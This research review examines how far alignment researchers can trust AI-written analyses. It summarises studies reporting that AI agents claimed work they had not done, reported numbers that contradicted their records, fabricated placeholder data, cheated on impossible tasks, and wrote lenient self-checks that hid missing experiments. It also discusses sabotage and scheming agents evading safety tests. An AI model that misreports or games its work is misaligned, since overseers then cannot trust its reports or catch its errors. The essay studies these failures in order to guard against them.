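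Newer agents have not solved the problem. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each of the 15 projects. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of whether the agent had reported its work honestly and accurately. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. (Many papers had more than one of these problems.)

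GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents failed it on every paper. The check was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21.

Some of these failures came from careless checking. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at each of two settings, but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked the completed experiments against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 scheduled runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient checking of this kind in 58 of the 64 projects they examined by hand. A reviewer could have found the gap by comparing the results with the original plan, but not by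 relying on the agent's completion report.

An AI, GPT-6 Astra, made the integrity judgments in this study too. It was also the highest-scoring agent, so its grading may have been biased towards its own work. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without revealing which agent had written each one. The AI judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. Its grading criteria covered 75% of their comments on scientific quality and impact, and its verdicts matched 64% of the comments covered. The comparison began with the scientists' comments, so it shows little about how often the judge found faults that a scientist would have dismissed.

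According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), no known study had checked integrity verdicts claim by claim against the judgments of people who could not see those verdicts. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes how this can happen when an experiment fails to run. The agent may generate placeholder data and continue as if the analysis had succeeded. The exact rates are uncertain, but different groups have found the same kind of problem.

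The apparent rate of misreporting also depends on how researchers define it. In Lee and colleagues' study, all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check. But Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code from the same model's work and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. They were looking for deception that made a conclusion more compelling, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted discrepancies that could have been careless, which could mislead readers too.

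### Finding errors with AI's help

Reviewers can also use AI to look for mistakes, though this may change how carefully they check the work themselves. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further analyses to test whether its conclusions were robust.

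Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves. The researchers classed an error as major if it could have affected the result being tested.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
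| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams (p = .006), although they did about as well on the other tasks. The difference between these two groups in minor errors found was not significant. The AI-led teams missed many errors but were not significantly more likely than the others to report false ones.

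Automation bias might explain why people with access to ChatGPT overlooked major errors, but the study offers little direct support for this. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that made more use of ChatGPT found more errors, though the differences were not significant. Members of the AI-assisted teams said afterwards that AI had sped up their work, but they were not significantly faster than the human-only teams at reproducing results or finding their first error.

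This experiment is the best evidence here on how AI assistance affects experts who check research, but it did not test how experts judge research done by AI, because people wrote all the papers. The teams also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, between February and November 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding errors.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured that improvement on policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July a version of OpenAI's Codex caught 99% in the main test. The 99% figure alone does not show how far a reviewer should trust a warning, because a checker can catch nearly every error and still raise many false alarms. But the poor performance of the AI-led teams in 2024 is no longer a good guide to what AI can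 detect.

### Alignment research with a measurable result

In some alignment research, a test can settle which method works better without an expert's judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. They proposed training methods, tested them and used the scores to decide what to try next. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen.

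For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on at least one of the problems. These people had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their results while the humans could not revise their ideas. The scoring made this a serious disadvantage for the humans. A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third would therefore score zero, as would one that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.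 On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have after one round of corrections.

The agents' top score was also the highest of about 150, so it overstates how good that method was. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The later tests partly address this problem, because the chosen methods still outperformed the untrained models. Those tests show that the methods work, but not how much better they are than human ideas.

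Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues got similar results from 30 searches that began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Every agent had read a survey of earlier research, so the experiment tested only whether a person needed to choose the starting point, not whether human ideas were useful at all.

People were still essential for choosing what to measure. When the agents tried to improve their score on a single benchmark, their methods did not generalize well. But for problems that several good benchmarks can measure, experienced researchers would probably be wrong to dismiss an agent's method in favor of their own untested idea. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

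### Judging alignment proposals

There is no such test for whether a proposed alignment project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. For each research question, four researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

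Before the discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only preferences in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of the other pair, so the increase did not come merely from people adopting their partner's opinion. Some researchers had misread a proposal the first time, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

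The confidence filter also removed many difficult cases, so discussion may account for only part of the improvement. The final benchmark included 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on these was 77%. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The 77% therefore applies only to proposals that at least one researcher confidently considered much better or worse than another. The initial 53% probably better reflects how often two experts agree when they independently read similar proposals. The same model wrote all the proposals, so some may have been about equally good. Even so, one senior researcher's opinion of an AI's proposal seems to be a poor predictor of another's. If a researcher rejects a proposal that a colleague likes, that alone is weak evidence of a bias against AI.

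Baig and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict which proposals researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is hard to distinguish from luck. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one addressed it.

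Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A low score means that a model disagreed with experienced researchers, who could be wrong themselves. Still, high scores on other tests don't show that a model can replace an experienced colleague when a researcher wants a second opinion on a proposal.

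### AI judges and their own biases

AI reviewers may still be useful for finding specific faults. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, they identified many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious. However, they also listed many minor problems, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents usually added caveats in response instead of redesigning the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both final papers were poor, the experiments cannot show whether the harsher reviewers would have recognised a good one.

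AI judges can also be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 87% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 58%. A researcher who asks for only one AI review may therefore get a grade that would change if they asked again.

A language model may also favour work from a particular source. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, without telling them how well either performed. All eight models rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models rated an "LLM agent" even lower than an "algorithm".

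The researchers then adapted Dietvorst and colleagues' betting experiment. They showed the models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked which forecaster they would bet on next. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better one in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better forecaster would have bet on the algorithm half of the time. The models chose the algorithm in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would commit another crime. For diagnosing heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

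The models expressed more trust in humans than in algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithms after they were shown predictions from both. This is almost the reverse of what Dietvorst and colleagues found in people, who were willing to use an algorithm until they saw its mistakes. Bo and colleagues describe the models' stated trust and their bets as inconsistent. However, the models were shown past performance only when betting, which may explain part of the difference.

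These results come from models available in mid-2024, and none of the tasks involved judging a research paper. But they show that asking a language model whether it trusts AI is a poor way to find out whether it will favour AI. A laboratory that uses a model to compare human and AI research could test the model for this bias by having it review the same papers twice, with the human and AI author labels swapped the second time.

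## What the findings predict for senior alignment researchers

No published experiment seems to have measured how much senior alignment researchers rely on analyses by AI agents, or whether they would rely more on the same analyses from a colleague. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI output and see whether they catch the flaws, but its author is no longer seriously working on the project and thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. The closest completed test is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which found that human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged AI safety research from honest research. Those auditors were looking for sabotage, while a researcher reading an agent's analysis is usually deciding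 whether to use it.

Predictions about this group therefore have to come from studies of radiologists, judges, forecasters and volunteers, whose situations differ from theirs in several ways.

### How the situation differs from the laboratory

A participant who guesses a stranger's weight receives a single number as advice, whereas an alignment researcher receives an argument or an experiment with many parts, and may accept the data, reject the interpretation and reuse the code. Weight on advice can measure part of this response if researchers state how probable they think the main claim is before and after reading. But an argument also supplies reasons, and Jones and colleagues found that a conversation could persuade people of false answers as well as true ones.

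Alignment researchers also have to wait longer for the correct answers. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues saw them during the experiment, but a claim that a training method will still work on much more capable models can't be tested directly until those models exist. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people favoured accurate models over inaccurate ones only when they learned the right answers. Researchers without such feedback may judge an agent by its record on easier tasks, which can mislead them. Some of the best models on general tests scored near chance when Baig and colleagues asked them to judge safety proposals.

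Alignment researchers can rerun an agent's code, which most participants in advice experiments could not do. Rerunning it should expose invented results and numbers that contradict the records, but not a badly designed experiment, which gives the same misleading result every time. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment plans from published machine learning papers, one faithful to the original and the other with a planted flaw. The flawed plan typically changed only 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed plan changed something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which change had caused the result.

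Senior researchers usually have their own view before they read an analysis, and they will probably be as attached to that view as other people are to their first estimates. Their knowledge of the technology should stop them from expecting an agent to be perfect, but it doesn't guarantee that they will know what the agent can do. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators foresaw the agents' poor judgment but underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

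Advice experiments seldom include an advisor that deliberately misleads people, as an AI agent might. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Identical analyses from a colleague and an AI can therefore deserve different weights. An experiment that varied only whether an analysis was labeled as human or AI work would count this difference as algorithm aversion, even if the reader was using real information about the source.

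### Five predictions

The table lists predictions for five situations, based on the earlier findings. The percentages are rough judgments of how likely each prediction is to hold.

| When an agent's analysis... | Senior researchers will probably... | Confidence | Result that would refute this |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows its method beating theirs on a test the agent had not seen | adopt the method | 80% | Most keep their own method |
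| argues against their view of a conceptual question | move less than a third of the way towards its conclusion | 75% | They move a third of the way or more on average |
| comes after they caught the agent fabricating a result | rely on it less than before, but with a smaller drop than for a colleague who did the same | 60% | No drop, or a drop at least as large as for the colleague |
| is fluent and supports their view | miss more of its flaws than if it opposed their view | 75% | They find at least as many flaws |
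| is too long to check before they must decide | accept it nearly as often when it is flawed as when it is sound | 65% | They accept sound analyses at least 20 percentage points more often |

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants watched a model outperform them and still bet on their own forecasts, which may make the prediction about benchmarks seem odd. But unlike those participants, who could not adjust the model, a researcher can modify a method and test it again. And most students in Filiz and colleagues' experiment did choose the more accurate program, even with a company's survival at stake.

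Researchers are more likely to trust a benchmark score too much. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily verified score even to AIs they don't trust, but that humans still have to decide which scores are worth improving. The AIs also have to achieve the score without cheating. Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat experienced researchers' ideas, detected cheating in 2.4% of cases and excluded them, but any cheating they missed would have looked like progress.

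Researchers can't use a score to settle a conceptual question, such as whether a deceptive model could pass a particular safety test. The national security professionals and the trial attorneys both moved less than 30% of the way towards the advice they received, even when it came from people, so senior researchers will probably resist a colleague's contrary analysis too.

Some of this resistance would be reasonable. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) scored AI models mainly on how closely their ratings of arguments about philosophy and AI risk matched experts' ratings. The best model scored 73.6, while the highest achievable score was probably about 91.

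The effect of a fabrication on trust should depend on what the reader expected. A researcher might be 99% sure that a colleague is honest and fabricates results in only 0.1% of papers, but allow a 1% chance that the colleague does so in 30%. One proven fabrication lowers the probability that the colleague is honest to 25% and raises the expected rate of fabrication from 0.4% to 23%. The same researcher might think an agent is equally likely to fabricate results in 20% or 40% of its papers. Catching the agent fabricating once raises its expected rate only from 30% to 33%. The researcher loses far more trust in the colleague, but still expects the colleague to fabricate less often than the agent.

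This would reverse the usual finding that people punish an algorithm's mistakes more than a person's. The prediction applies only to researchers who already expect agents to fabricate results, and Lee and colleagues' findings give them good reason to expect it. A researcher who had thought the agent was honest might react as strongly as they would to a colleague who fabricated results. People also don't always revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so this is the least certain of the five predictions.

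A reader who likes a conclusion has less reason to look for flaws in the argument. The closest evidence comes from two studies. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up right answers more often when a source seemed to support the model. In the other, radiologists seem to have searched less carefully when an AI missed a cancer. Neither study varied whether the advice matched the reader's existing view, so this prediction goes beyond the evidence. The effect of fluency is less certain still. Language models may have a similar weakness. Ebadian and colleagues found that models that chose the flawed plan sometimes treated added detail, disclosure or common practice as a sign of sound method.

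When an analysis is too long to check, a reader with no time to open the code and logs has little evidence to judge it by. The AI auditor in Luo and colleagues' study did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Researchers in that position may rely on the agent's reputation or on whether they already agree with the conclusion. This prediction doesn't assume that deadlines make people more trusting, since Shaw and Nave found no such effect.

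### How errors could add up to false confidence

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how such mistakes could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous AI, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. In its scenario, each AI agent in a series helps researchers decide whether the next is safe. The researchers want to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

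This estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't put an AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to run substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from the results about its behaviour elsewhere.

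Senior alignment researchers also have to combine many results whose uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an agent is safe but all share an assumption about how agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safe agent would always pass each paper's test and a scheming one would pass half the time. Ten independent passes would then lower the probability of scheming from 50% to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test, the probability falls only to about 9%. An overall assessment that treated the passes as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper reported its results correctly.

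Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
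- Agents that share training data and internal parameters are likely to share errors.
- They produce so much research that reviewers may overlook connections between results.
- Some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for any human to follow.

Training an agent on reviewers' approval will mostly remove the kind of error the reviewers could already catch. If the agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, 40 of the 45 errors they miss are subtle.

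In many sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists, for example, dropped the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and a better theory counted against it. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct theirs in time, because they might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after deploying the AI.

The claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human errors rests mostly on argument, with limited direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that agents misreport their work, but testers caught them. Studies of doctors given wrong advice are better evidence that experts miss an AI's errors. None of them compares how often reviewers catch equally serious errors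 by people and by AI, so the claim is plausible but untested.

### The more hopeful view

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. He develops this view in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), pointing out that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. For example, in an automated audit, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result.

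Leike's immediate aim is to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. He expects researchers to understand what it is doing, because it will be working in their field at roughly their level. If agents are poor at choosing what to study, they could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times.

The experts who reviewed Kirgis and colleagues' AI-written papers easily saw that the work was poor, which supports Leike. But better papers will have subtler flaws, and a reviewer can understand a paper without finding what is wrong with it. Replication removes errors from chance or carelessness, but if the same model repeats an experiment with the same mistaken assumption, it will probably get the same wrong answer. Leike also acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although these were the focus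 of its research on overseeing AI for much of 2025. He replies that decisions about research taste take up only a small share of researchers' time. Those decisions could still determine whether the rest of the work is useful.

Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, thinks the answer depends on the kind of research. He is optimistic about work that researchers can check with experiments or formal proofs, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking the rest, such as tools that examine a model's internal workings.

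Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that combining experimental results into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, and they all worry about that final judgment. They differ on how far researchers can get before they need AI to help with it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even routine experiments involve many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. If those judgments matter, checking only the obviously conceptual parts of a project will miss many errors.

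### What each mistake costs

Rejecting a sound analysis carries a safety risk, even though it may look like the safe choice. Carlsmith warns that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, those researchers may run out of time.

If accepting a flawed analysis is *k* times as bad as rejecting a sound one, a researcher should accept an analysis only when the probability that it is sound exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 99% when accepting a flawed analysis is 99 times as bad.

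A researcher could therefore accept one analysis and reject another that is just as likely to be sound. A 90% chance of being sound is enough for a training method that a colleague will test again next week, but far too low for an analysis that would settle whether to deploy a dangerous system. Checking such an analysis may not make it reliable enough. If a check catches 80% of flawed analyses and never rejects sound ones, an analysis that passes still has about a 2% chance of being flawed. The check would have to catch about 91% to bring that down to 1%.

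Experience may not teach researchers how much to trust agents. Like recruiters who turn down good applicants, they seldom learn that an analysis they rejected was sound. In experimental work, this could make them too sceptical of agents. In conceptual work, they may not discover whether they wrongly rejected a sound analysis or accepted a flawed one.

### Practices with some support

Nobody seems to have tested how to help alignment researchers judge AI-written analyses, but studies of other tasks support a few precautions.

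Before opening an agent's analysis, researchers can write down their own answer and their confidence in it, and keep that answer out of the agent's prompt. They can see later how much the analysis changed their view, though this won't stop them from deferring to a wrong analysis.

Hiding the author's name during a first review would remove any effect of the AI label. Reviewers should still learn the source before they make a final decision, because an agent's history of fabrication or possible sabotage is relevant. Blind review also can't correct for work that looks better than it is, as the AI ideas did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

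Laboratories can also keep a scored record of each agent's work, with separate scores for different kinds of task. The record should include a random sample of rejected analyses that are followed up anyway, or it will miss good analyses that were wrongly rejected. Where no outcome is available, two researchers can score an analysis separately and then discuss their disagreements, which probably helped the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study to agree.

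Another precaution would be to have human reviewers name an analysis's most serious flaw before giving an overall verdict. Results from AI judges suggest this might help. Every model Ebadian and colleagues tested was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored plans one at a time than when it compared two. On a harder set of pairs, two models did better when told that one plan contained a flaw and asked to identify it.

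### An experiment to test the predictions

Sixty researchers with at least five years' experience in alignment would each judge 12 analyses: four benchmarked methods, four experiment plans and four conceptual arguments. Two weeks earlier, they would say which standard methods they would use for several problems and rate how likely various claims were to be true. The experimenters could then give each person six analyses that supported their views and six that opposed them. Half the analyses in each set would contain a planted flaw.

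*Tampered ML* could supply many of the experiment plans. Graduate-level reviewers checked a sample of its pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all the pairs are valid. Two specialists should therefore confirm each flaw first. Cooper and colleagues' collection of 1,461 expert-rated arguments could supply the conceptual material. Participants might recognise published experiments, so some plans should come from finished but unpublished projects.

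An AI agent and a human researcher would write each analysis together, so the experimenters could truthfully name either as a contributor. Four of the first eight analyses would carry the agent's name, and the other four the researcher's. Participants would then learn that one of the eight contained a result invented by the agent or, for half of the participants, by the researcher. The last four analyses would carry the name of whichever contributor had invented the result. Participants would agree beforehand that some material might mislead them, and would learn the truth at the end.

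Participants would have ten minutes with only the text for half of the analyses, and an hour with any code and logs for the rest. The whole task would take about seven hours.

After each analysis, participants would again estimate the probability that its main claim was true, list any flaws, and decide whether to build on the analysis, check it further or reject it. The main measure would be how much more often they chose to build on sound analyses than on flawed ones, separately for each label. Algorithm aversion would lead them to build on fewer sound analyses when the label named the agent rather than the researcher, while over-reliance on AI would lead them to build on more flawed ones.

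Each label would appear on 360 analyses. If the judgments were independent, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in how often participants built on analyses with each label. After the fabrication, it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more between the labels.

Recruiting 60 senior researchers would be difficult. *TasteVal* (2026), which compared how well AI systems and experts plan experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, and Chen and colleagues recruited 28. With 28 participants, the smallest overall label effect that the experiment could reliably detect would rise to about 15 points, so several laboratories would probably need to run it together.
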